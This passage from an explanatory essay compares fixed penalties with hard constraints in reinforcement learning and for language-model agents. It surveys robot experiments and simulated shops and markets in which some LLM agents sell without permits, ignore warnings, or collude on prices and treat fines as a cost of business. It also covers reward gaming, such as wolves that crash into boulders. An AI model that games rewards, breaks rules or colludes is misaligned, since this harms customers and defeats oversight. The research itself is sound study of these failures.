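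Even when a single policy would satisfy the limit, λ can overshoot. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The agent is then too cautious until λ comes back down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reduces these swings by making λ also respond to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast the cost is changing.

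The designer still has to choose some settings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the robot tasks, warns that a high starting value for λ makes early exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing the task. A large step size causes wide swings, and a small one slows learning.

### Charging only for the excess

A fixed λ charges the agent for every unit of cost, including those within the limit. This is why too high a value makes it overcautious. The designer can instead charge only for cost above the limit, so that the problem becomes

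maximise J − κ × max(0, J_C − d)

where κ is the number of points for each unit of excess. With the original three policies, neither the cautious nor the middle one pays anything, and the reckless one scores 100 − 25κ. The middle policy wins whenever κ is above 0.8, whether it is 1 or 1,000. If its return falls to 72, it still beats the other two whenever κ is above 1.12, although no ordinary λ could select it.

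If the agent can mix policies, its best choice is the mixture that returns 75. From there, each further unit of cost adds 1 point, so any κ above 1 keeps the agent within the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a penalty on the excess gives the same solutions as the constraint once κ is at least as large as the right λ. Such a penalty is called exact. If κ equals λ, as at κ = 1 here, mixtures that exceed the limit can tie with the correct one, so it is safer to set κ a little higher.

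The American fuel-economy penalty had the same form, because carmakers paid only for the amount by which they missed the standard, and several paid it for years. A charge on the excess acts as a limit rather than a price only if the penalty rate, κ, is high enough. Doubling the returns doubles the minimum κ required, but setting κ well above that minimum does not make the best policy any more cautious.

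A smooth penalty does not hold the agent to the limit as well. Suppose the penalty is κ times the square of the excess, e, so that going over by 0.1 is barely penalised. The agent in the example gains 1 point for each unit of excess and loses κe², so it goes over the limit by 1/(2κ). That is 0.5 units when κ = 1 and 0.05 when κ = 10, and it never reaches zero. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. An excess of 0.05 may not matter much, though, and a designer who cares about it can lower the target slightly. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a squared penalty as its main method and an exact penalty for problems that are not smooth.

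In theory κ can be as large as the designer likes, but learning algorithms work from samples and approximations. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their approximation grows in proportion to κ. They partly address this by rescaling the learning signals to a standard size, and report that a single κ then works well across tasks. Rescaling should also help when returns double, because the rescaled reward signal stays the same.

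An excess charge is also harder to program. A program can deduct λ at the moment of a collision, but it needs many episodes to estimate whether the average cost is above 25. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a different version, in which a second network predicts the future cost from each situation and the agent is penalized if the prediction is above a limit.

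All of this concerns average cost, so an exact penalty can still produce an agent that is reckless in 37.5% of episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead constrain the excess within each episode, so a cautious episode does not make up for a reckless one. In the task where their other agent went over the limit 36.4% of the time, the agent trained this way did so 9.4% of the time, with slightly less return.

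### The cost of a wrong guess

Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive penalties in a small experiment. They trained a classifier to sort 400 artificial points into two equal classes, and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Without this requirement, the average was about 50% and the classifier got nearly every point right, so it had to make mistakes to meet the requirement.

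They tried 20 fixed penalties from 0 to 100. At every value up to 1, the average probability was at most 54%. The next value, 2.15, raised it to 75% and reduced accuracy to 74%. Larger values reduced accuracy to about 50%. The adaptive method reached the 70% target with 84% accuracy.

Most of this ten-point difference probably comes from the wide spacing of the penalties. The adaptive method settled at λ = 1.83, which lies between two of the values Ramirez and colleagues tried, and they acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that hit the target. The fixed penalty also overshot the target by five points, which by itself lowers accuracy. More persuasively, the adaptive method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, so its settings needed much less careful tuning than the penalty did.

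Searching for a penalty takes time as well. In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a network for recognising handwritten digits to use at most half of its connections. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that left 50.5% in use, which was within their tolerance. Adjusting the penalty during training could have reached the target in one run, and it added less than 2% to the time a run took. But the wrong penalties barely affected accuracy on the training examples, which was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including one that kept only a quarter of the connections.

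The other objection to a fixed penalty is that it makes a company harder to hold accountable. If a company says that its language model must give no unsafe answers, anyone can check whether it does. If the company instead trains the model with a penalty for unsafe answers, it can lower the penalty to make the model more helpful, and the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a stated limit from zero to five unsafe answers in a thousand would be much harder to overlook.

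Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons to keep fixed penalties, which are simple, fit standard training software, and often produce acceptable results with moderate tuning. Adaptive methods can oscillate or fail to settle, and the basic version fails on the paper's own cosine example unless the designer adds damping. An agent that stays within a limit during training may break it in use, but so may an agent trained with a penalty.

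The best argument for a fixed penalty is that some harms are matters of degree. Cooter's advice to set a price when the harm is measurable applies to reward functions too. Suppose a delivery robot scratches its paintwork in narrow passages, each scratch costs $3 to repair, and the reward is the profit in dollars. Then the right penalty per scratch is λ = 3. If deliveries become twice as valuable, the robot should accept more scratches, and a fixed limit on scratches would make it skip profitable deliveries.

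## Experiments in which trained agents pay the penalty

An agent may break a limit because doing so raises its score even after the penalty, or because it has learned badly. Comparing its penalised score, J − λJ_C, with what a compliant policy would have scored shows which explanation applies. If the agent's score is higher, the penalty is working as a price. If the compliant policy would have scored higher, the training failed, and a larger penalty may not help. Published experiments include many cases of both, and the papers do not always distinguish them.

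### One point or five

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run round a circle with a radius of 10 units. The ant received more reward the faster it ran and the closer it kept to the circle. But about four-fifths of the circle lay outside a safe strip 6 units wide, and no wall stopped the ant from leaving the strip. Each step outside added 1 to the cost, which also included the estimated probability of leaving the strip within the next 20 steps.

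With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ants maximised their reward and ran up what the paper calls massive costs. With a coefficient of 5, they kept their costs down and never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues also tried 50, and they show returns and costs only as curves. (The printed formula adds the penalty to the reward. This must be a slip, because adding it would encourage the ant to leave the strip.)

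The ants with a coefficient of 1 seem to treat the penalty as a price, but those with a coefficient of 5 don't seem to have weighed the penalty against the reward and chosen to avoid it. At any coefficient, running a narrow loop well inside the strip would have scored better than earning nothing, because it would have earned some reward with almost no penalty. Probably, an ant that cannot yet steer soon leaves the strip if it moves much, so early in training it scores best by hardly moving and never learns how much reward running can earn.

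Constrained Policy Optimization, the method that gives the paper its name, in effect works out a new coefficient at every step instead of using a fixed one. Before each small change to the policy, the program estimates how the change would affect return and cost. It looks for the change that raises the return most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit, which was 10 for the ant. The method kept the cost close to the limit.

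Achiam and colleagues also tested an adaptive penalty, under which the ant stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 rounds of training. Then it learned to run, and the penalised quantity rose faster than the penalty could adjust. In a simpler task, starting the penalty coefficient at 1,000 prevented violations but substantially reduced the return.

### The same penalty on six robots

A year later, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tried to reduce the strain on simulated robots' motors. It set a limit of 25% on the average torque, or turning force, that a robot applied. Tessler and colleagues trained each of six robots with four fixed penalty coefficients and with an adaptive one. Each table cell gives the torque and then the return.

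| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
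| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

At λ = 0.00001 the penalty is a price, but a trivial one. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six motors, earned more than 2,400 points and lost about 0.02 to penalties, if the cost adds up the motors' torque over an episode of 1,000 steps.

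At λ = 0.1, the ant lost 23% of the return it had earned without a penalty and stayed well under the torque limit, while the swimmer lost 83% and still exceeded the limit. Tessler and colleagues attribute such differences to how much return each robot can earn. Without a penalty, the swimmer earned 94 points and the ant 1,313, so the same deduction takes a much larger share of the swimmer's return.

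That explanation does not fit the half-cheetah. It can earn about 3,000 points, so a penalty of 0.1 should have deterred it less than it deterred the ant, but its return fell to nothing. On the same assumption about how penalties add up, those for running at full speed would have totalled only about 230 points. Tessler and colleagues give an explanation that fits better. An agent's return is low early in training and rises later, but a fixed penalty applies in full from the start. The half-cheetah may have learned to save torque before it learned how much it could earn by running.

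The swimmer at λ = 0.1 seems to have learned badly too. It earned 17 points but lost roughly 66 to penalties, when a motionless swimmer would have lost none. Some of its torque was probably random exploration, because the figures come from agents still in training.

Luck also affects these results. The humanoid earned nearly twice as much with λ = 0.1 as with no penalty, even though an agent with no penalty could have used the same policy and kept the whole reward. So the numbers in the table reflect both the effect of the penalty and how well each training run went.

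With the adaptive penalty, three of the six robots ended over the limit, by at most 1.7 percentage points. The method did worst on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward without one. The adaptive coefficient starts at zero, so the walker must have gone over the limit at some point in training, and the penalties that followed may have kept it from learning to walk well.

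### Bold and timid drivers

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, the predecessor of the Safety Gymnasium tasks. Its agents had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Agents trained on reward alone got the highest returns and went far over the cost limit. They faced no penalty for collisions, so this is not an example of agents paying one. Agents trained with an adaptive penalty stayed around the limit but got much lower returns. Constrained Policy Optimization, which had kept the ant so close to its limit, often went over on these harder tasks.

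Racing drivers may touch each other but may not barge an opponent off the track, and human stewards judge whether contact was fair. A simple cost limit does not solve this problem for a racing agent. When Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, which it presented in 2022, it therefore deducted points for any collision, whoever caused it, with further deductions for running into the car in front and for other unsporting contact. If the deductions are too small, such an agent gains places by pushing past its opponents. If they are too large, it gives way whenever another car comes near, which a human driver can exploit.

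The designers had to find the balance by trial. In July 2021 a team of human champions beat Sophy's team by 86 points to 70. In October Sophy's team won by 104 to 52. Between the two events the designers had also enlarged the network and trained it against better opponents, so the change in results doesn't show what effect the penalties had. But the case suggests why someone might choose a penalty over a hard constraint, since a rule against all contact would have been easy to state but would have produced a poor racing driver.

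### When only the learner pays

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) filled in the large gaps between the coefficients that Tessler and colleagues had tried. It tested eight values between 0.00001 and 100 on five of the same types of robot, again counting torque as the cost, with a limit of 0.4. Coefficients up to 0.1 mostly gave high returns and high torque, while coefficients of 1 or more mostly gave low returns and low torque. No single value was good for every robot.

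More surprisingly, a large coefficient did not always keep the torque down. With λ at 1, 10 or 100, the half-cheetah's torque fell quickly at first, but it rose again, along with the return, between about 100,000 and 500,000 training steps.

Hu and colleagues blame the way they trained the robots. A population of agents explored the task, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the ones that earned the most reward, regardless of how much torque they used. A separate learner trained on the population's experiences, and the penalty applied only to this learner. The population therefore kept supplying it with examples of rule-breaking that earned high rewards. The setup resembles a company that fines its managers for breaches but promotes whoever brings in the most money.

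This explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because the learner presumably also subtracted the penalty from the population's experiences. Their remedy gives the explanation some support. They ranked the population partly by torque and gave each member an adaptive penalty. Only the resulting agents met the limit on the hopper and the swimmer, and neither change worked as well alone. No method in the comparison met the limit on the half-cheetah or the walker.

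### Crashing to stop the clock

A penalty can also lead an agent to break one rule to avoid the penalty for breaking another. Designers often deduct a little reward for every second an agent takes, to make it hurry, and a larger fixed amount for a crash, which ends the episode. If the expected time penalties add up to more than the crash penalty, the agent loses less reward by crashing.

The best-known example is a wolf-and-sheep game that became popular on Chinese social media in 2021. According to the accounts that circulated, in each 20-second round a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 points per second and lost 1 point for hitting a boulder. After long training, the wolves often ran straight into a boulder.

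A wolf that hunted for the full 20-second round and caught nothing lost 2 points, while one that hit a boulder at once lost 1. A wolf with a chance q of catching one sheep would average 10q − 2 points by hunting for the full round, so hunting beat crashing only if q was above 10%. A clumsy wolf therefore did better by crashing. A skilled wolf would have scored far more by hunting, but a wolf that crashes in the first second gets no practice. A crash penalty above 2 points would have removed the incentive to crash. The story reached the public through social media and the press rather than a published experiment, so its details may be inaccurate.

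Tessler and colleagues used a similar reward for a simulated Mars rover, which had to cross a grid of rocks. Each step cost 0.01 points, and hitting a rock ended the episode at a cost of λ, which started at 0.6. Losses one step later counted 99% as much, so a rover that wandered for ever would lose

0.01 + 0.0099 + 0.009801 + … = 1 point

Crashing straight away therefore brought a smaller total penalty than never arriving, but reaching the goal brought a smaller one still if the rover could do it within 91 steps. A rover that had not yet found the goal might easily have learned to crash. Tessler and colleagues began many early episodes from random squares, which put some rovers close to the goal. They describe rovers that learned to reach it, taking longer and safer routes when the permitted risk of a crash was lower.

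### Heating an office

Paying a penalty is easier to distinguish from failing to learn in a recent study of heating and cooling than in the robot experiments. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) used a competition in which one program must control the temperature of buildings it has never seen. The competition adds up discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the lowest total wins. Discomfort depends on how far each occupied room is outside its permitted temperature range.

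Every five minutes, the first controller used a simple model of each room to predict the effect of the possible settings and chose the cheapest, rather than learning a policy by trial and error. It ran with a hard limit on room temperature and with penalties of different sizes for leaving the permitted range. The table gives the weighted scores in thousandths of a point per step.

| Rule for room temperature | Discomfort, training buildings | Energy and carbon, training buildings | Total, training buildings | Total, 48 new buildings |
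|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty of 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the controller cut energy use and carbon emissions by 44% and mostly stopped keeping people comfortable, because it calculated that the savings outweighed the penalty. With a penalty of 100,000, it behaved exactly as it did under the hard limit.

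The penalty of 10,000 was the best choice by a small margin on the training buildings, but it did 3.9% worse than the hard limit on the new ones. It did 11.6% worse in Phoenix but no worse in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. Keeping occupants comfortable takes more energy in some buildings and climates than in others, so a penalty that is just large enough in one place is too small in another. A designer can avoid this by setting a very large penalty, but could just as well set a hard limit.

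The hard limit was not always the better rule. On the training buildings, Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding one unit of discomfort used about 0.15 units' worth of energy and carbon. The competition valued comfort at 0.6, four times as much, so avoiding discomfort was worthwhile. When they rescored the same runs with comfort valued below 0.15, some of the controllers that incurred the penalty beat the one that obeyed the limit, by 28% in the most extreme case. Becker would have expected this, because below that value the energy and carbon saved by a breach are worth more than the comfort lost.

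### Three ways to train the same controller

Chen and colleagues then trained reinforcement-learning agents to set the airflow and heating in each room. Some agents had a fixed penalty for discomfort, equal to the competition's weight. Others had an adaptive penalty that started at the same level and rose whenever average discomfort exceeded 0.3 thousandths of a point.

The remaining agents used projection, which corrects an action before it takes effect. Suppose the agent chooses an airflow and a heating level that would leave a room too cold. The program uses a model of the room to find the combinations that would keep it within the permitted range, then applies the one nearest to the agent's choice. If no combination would work, the agent's choice goes through unchanged. Projection is close to a hard constraint, but it is only as accurate as the model.

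The table gives the total score and, after the comma, the part due to discomfort, again in thousandths of a point per step. The figures at 50,000 and 400,000 steps are averages of three training runs, and those at later steps are averages of two.

| Steps of training | Fixed penalty | Adaptive penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3, 21.9 | 93.2, 21.3 | 61.4, 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9, 5.7 | 46.6, 2.2 | 43.7, 0.10 |
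| 1.2 million | 48.7, 10.1 | 37.8, 0.6 | 40.0, 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1, 21.2 | 28.0, 1.6 | 57.2, 0.13 |

After 3 million steps, the agents with a fixed penalty left people about as uncomfortable as they had near the start. They would have scored better by keeping people comfortable, because the penalty was about four times the reward they would have lost by doing so. They had therefore failed to learn, rather than learned to accept the penalty. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all the rooms in a building shared one reward and discomfort in any one room was hard to distinguish. The adaptive coefficient, which reached 50 or more by the end, strengthened the signal.

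If that is right, a penalty in reinforcement learning has to make the breach unprofitable and also be noticeable enough for the agent to learn from. The fixed penalty was large enough to make the breach unprofitable but too small for the agent to learn from. Becker's inequality covers only profitability, since his offenders already know the fine and the chance of paying it.

The fixed penalty needed only the competition's formula, but the agents had to break the rule to learn it. The adaptive penalty needed a threshold and a step size, and it allowed a lot of discomfort early on. It ended with the best score, although discomfort in the test buildings was still about five times the threshold. Projection kept people comfortable from the start, but someone had to build a model that predicts the next temperature from each setting. Such a model may not exist for a requirement that depends on distant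 or unpredictable outcomes.

Projection also got worse with time. After about 1.3 million steps, its agents used more and more energy, though people stayed comfortable. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. The agent may learn as if its own choice had produced the result, when the program had replaced that choice with a corrected one.

Each method had only two long runs, so the ranking could easily change. The gap between the learned controllers and the simple one is less uncertain. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the calculating controller with a hard limit scored 0.0119, while the best trained agent, which had an adaptive penalty, scored 0.0354, about three times worse.

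### How often adaptive penalties miss

Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average cost near the end of training for the basic adaptive penalty, the damped version that also responds to how fast the cost is changing, and their own method, CSPO. CSPO adds a correction whenever the agent is over the limit and adjusts the strength of that correction to how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

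| Task | Basic | Damped | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 |
| Car, buttons | 25.8 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| Car, goal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| Point robot, goal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 23.7 |

The basic and damped penalties each ended over the limit on four of the nine tasks. Both methods push the cost towards the limit of 25, so random variation will leave it slightly above about half the time. Only three of the eight excesses are clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty, and only two exceed the limit by more than 10%.

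The largest excess over the cost limit did not come with a higher return. In the task where a car presses buttons, the damped penalty led to a cost of 32.7 and a return of −1.36, while the basic penalty led to a lower cost and a return of 0.52. Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the limit on at least four tasks, as it often had in Safety Gym.

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and chose one of its settings separately for the running and the navigation tasks. On the hopper and the swimmer, it had the lowest cost and the highest return of these three methods.

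An agent can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by letting the agent see how much cost it has accumulated in the current episode. The agent receives no penalty while the total is within the limit. When the total passes the limit, the agent is penalised for the whole amount at once, and after that for each further unit.

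With a limit of 25 and λ = 2, an episode that costs 25 incurs no penalty, and one that costs 26 incurs a penalty of 52 points. Cooter described the same jump in legal sanctions. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the chance of exceeding the limit as small as the designer likes, and they report that their agents did better than leading methods on return, on keeping to the limit, or on both. But once an agent exceeds the limit, each further unit of cost adds only 2 points to the penalty, so the penalty works as a price again.

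## Language-model agents facing simulated fines

For the simulated robots trained with a penalty coefficient λ, the penalty was only a lower score. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out, usually reads about the fine in its instructions or in a warning after a breach. It has had no training on that particular fine.

The agent may weigh the fine against the gain from breaking the rule, as offenders do in Becker's model. It may obey the rule for its own sake, in which case the size of the fine makes no difference. Or it may overlook the rule and break it even when doing so loses money.

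Suppose an agent runs a shop where each sale without a permit earns $300 and always brings a $500 fine. An agent that weighs the fine against the earnings and one that obeys the rule will both get the permit, so an experimenter has to change the setup to tell them apart.

| Change | Weighs the fine | Obeys the rule | Overlooks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine falls to $100 | Starts selling without a permit | Still complies | Still breaks it |
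| Gain rises to $900 | Starts selling without a permit | Still complies | Still breaks it |
| Chance of detection falls to 1 in 10 | Starts selling without a permit | Still complies | Still breaks it |
| Agent gets a reminder to check permits | No change | No change | Starts complying |

Real agents may both weigh the money and care about the rule. An agent that cares about rules could also respond to the size of a fine, because a large fine may suggest that the rule is important. Calling the same $500 a fee would help to separate the two motives, because an agent that only weighs money should treat a fee and a fine alike.

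### Points against pain

*Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of a penalty, although the penalty was described pain rather than a fine. The researchers told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions the highest-scoring option came with pain of a stated intensity, and in others a lower-scoring option came with pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Command R+ each showed at least one trade-off, in which they usually chose fewer points once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at any intensity.

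A model that avoids pain only above a certain intensity seems to be weighing the penalty, while one that avoids it at any intensity seems closer to following a rule. But the pain existed only as words in the prompt, and a model may have written what a person in that position would do. The experiment shows that some models can adjust their choices to the stated size of a penalty, but not that they feel anything or would respond to a real fine in the same way.

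These models are now old. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes a newer test in which models moved around a virtual environment with costs and rewards attached to their choices. The models' stated preferences often matched their choices, but more closely for some models and conditions than for others.

### Selling without a permit

Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, put 15 recent models in charge of a simulated export shop. Each model had ten runs of 30 simulated days and started each run with $80,000. Some products needed an approval before the shop could sell them in a given country, and approvals cost money and took time. The program fined every sale made without one. For the k-th such sale, the fine was

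max($500, 15% of the order's value) × min(k, 5)

On small orders, the first violation therefore cost $500, the second $1,000, and each one from the fifth onward $2,500. The table gives averages per run for seven of the models. The order margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the product, shipping, tariffs and insurance.

| Model | Fines | Order margin | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
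| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,900 | 52% | $188,488 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $100 | 39% | $168,867 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0 | 49% | $164,204 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0 | 45% | $117,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $6,200 | 35% | $93,066 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $39,650 | 30% | $40,804 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $51,750 | 12% | $20,856 |

MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations per run and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4. Neither appears to have been buying the right to sell without approval, because the fine was at least 75% of the order's value from the fifth violation onwards, and no model had an average margin above 52%.

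MiniMax's average fine is exactly what the formula gives if the $500 minimum applied to every fined order, meaning each order was worth at most about $3,333. At a 12% margin, an order of that size earns about $400, which is less than the first fine and about a sixth of the fifth, $2,500. Unsold stock lost 15% of its value at the end of a run, so a sale was worth somewhat more than its margin, but still far less than $2,500. MiniMax also set ordinary prices poorly. In one run it charged the same price for a product in every country and sold 98 of 142 orders below cost.

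In one of DeepSeek's runs, the model received an explicit warning about trading without a permit and acknowledged in its reasoning that it had to fix the missing certificate. But it never used the tools for checking requirements or submitting applications. It went on to commit 34 violations and owed $80,000, as much as it had started with. In the run that Pan and colleagues compare with this one, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the requirement, applied, and confirmed the approval before it reopened its American listings.

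The weakest models mostly seem to have failed to carry out a procedure. A larger fine probably wouldn't have made them more compliant, because they kept incurring fines even after the amount had risen fivefold.

The strong models are harder to interpret. Getting the approval was usually both lawful and profitable, so a model with a clean record may have been following the rules or just maximizing profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money and still paid some fines. At its margin, a $2,000 order earned $1,040 and a first fine cost $500, so it may have committed a few violations deliberately because they were profitable, or it may have made mistakes. The simulation can restore a shop to an earlier moment, so researchers could rerun the same decisions with a $50 fine to test which explanation is right.

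### Fining sellers that collude

Sellers collude when they keep prices high or divide up a market instead of competing. Language-model agents sometimes do this in simulated markets without being told to, and three studies from 2026 tried to stop them with penalties.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two agents acting as rival firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products. Each agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair used either the same model or different ones. Collusion meant that each firm specialised in one product and left the other to its rival. A program checked for this and responded with a warning, then a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspension from the market.

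Each condition had 90 runs. On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.10 without any rules, 3.02 with a written ban in the prompt, and 1.82 with the penalties. The share of runs with severe collusion was 50% without rules, 44% with the ban, and 5.6% with the penalties.

The fines were large compared with the gain from collusion. If the experiment used the same demand and costs as the earlier study it replicated, a firm earned about $1,444 a round by competing and $1,800 by taking one product for itself. Dividing the market was therefore worth an extra $356 a round, while the lowest fine was $630. Collusion would lose money if that fine were imposed in more than 56% of rounds, or if a fine at the 100% rate were imposed in more than 20%.

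However, the firms facing fines also received a notice every round that gave their status and told them to diversify across products. The written ban also told firms not to specialise, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference, but regular feedback might explain part of it. No group received the notices without the fines. The program also triggered penalties using the same kind of measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have learned to stay under the thresholds without competing much harder.

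*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found a much weaker effect. Its agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and set prices for competing products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, was $1.473, and a monopolist would have charged $1.925. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.669 on average. When a "Warden", another copy of the model, fined them, the average fell to $1.641, a difference well within the uncertainty.

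The Warden's fines were generally a few percent of profit. Without fines, each seller made $27.36 a period, compared with $22.30 at the competitive price, so a fine had to take more than 18% of profit to remove the gain from high prices. A 3% fine took only 82 cents, so on these numbers two perfectly calculating sellers would have treated it as a price worth paying.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used nearly the same pricing game with a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and hid the penalty by showing the agents only their profit after it was deducted. The program calculated each firm's penalty by multiplying a running total of its overcharges by a probability of detection that rose as prices stayed high.

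Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the agents' prices fell from 0.57 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. A search of the agents' written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear evidence that they had recognised a regulator. A keyword search could miss an agent that noticed an unexplained loss, but the agents can hardly have been obeying a rule that nobody had told them about. They must have been responding to the profits they saw, much as a trained agent responds to a lower score.

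Garra also tried a warning without a deduction, and the index fell to 0.24. Prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs with the warning and three of seven with the hidden penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

| | Choosing quantities | Warden's fines | Hidden deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three commercial models | Small DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
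| Penalty | 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension | A few percent of profit | Rises with the size and duration of the overcharge |
| Collusion without penalty | 3.10 out of 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Collusion with penalty | 1.82 out of 4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The two pricing studies also measured collusion differently, the first by profit and the second by price.

The size of the penalty explains a good deal, but the amount collected is a poor guide to that size, because a penalty that works leads people or agents to change what they do and so collects little. In the last 50 periods, Garra's hidden deduction took an average of only 4.7% of these agents' profit, close to the Warden's few percent. It would have taken about 17% if they had kept charging their original average of $1.73, and nearly half if they had charged the monopoly price.

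The size of the deduction does not fully explain the result, though. By Garra's formulas, two firms that held their price at $1.65 would each have kept about $26.90 a period after the deduction, compared with $22.30 if they had competed. Sellers that calculated perfectly and trusted each other would have gone on colluding at that price, but the agents ended up at $1.51. The deduction may have made it harder for them to learn that high prices were profitable, because past overcharges kept reducing later profits and every price rise brought an extra penalty. This is only a guess, since the evidence comes from one model and seven runs for each prompt.

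The small DeepSeek-R1 model may also have been too weak to respond sensibly to any fine. When the researchers told it to avoid collusion, its price rose to $1.90 and its profit fell, which hurt both buyers and sellers. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction. A fair comparison would test one model under all three schemes.

### How much the prompt decides

Both of Garra's prompts told agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Without a regulator, the index was 0.57 with the first prompt and −0.17 with the second, which means prices were slightly below the competitive level. This difference is larger than the effect of the hidden penalty.

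Written rules had less predictable effects. Under the ban in the quantity study, collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions alone do not reliably constrain agents trying to maximise profit.

*Law in Silico*, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, simulates a whole legal system. Language models play individuals and institutions, including a company that is instructed to maximise profit and comes into conflict with its workers. The simulated workers were better protected when the legal system functioned well, was transparent and could adapt.

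An agent told only to maximise profit has in effect been asked to act like Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only because of its penalties. If it breaks the law when the fine is small, it may just be following its instructions, and it might behave quite differently if told to run a profitable and lawful business. These simulations are therefore better evidence of how penalties affect agents with a given instruction than of what a model would do if its instructions left open how to weigh profit against the law. The case is still realistic, because companies will also give agents such instructions.

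### Refusing to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to follow the law rather than rely on penalties. They propose that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to take illegal actions on their behalf. Such an agent would refuse even if the gain from breaking the law exceeded the fine. The laws it would follow include core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

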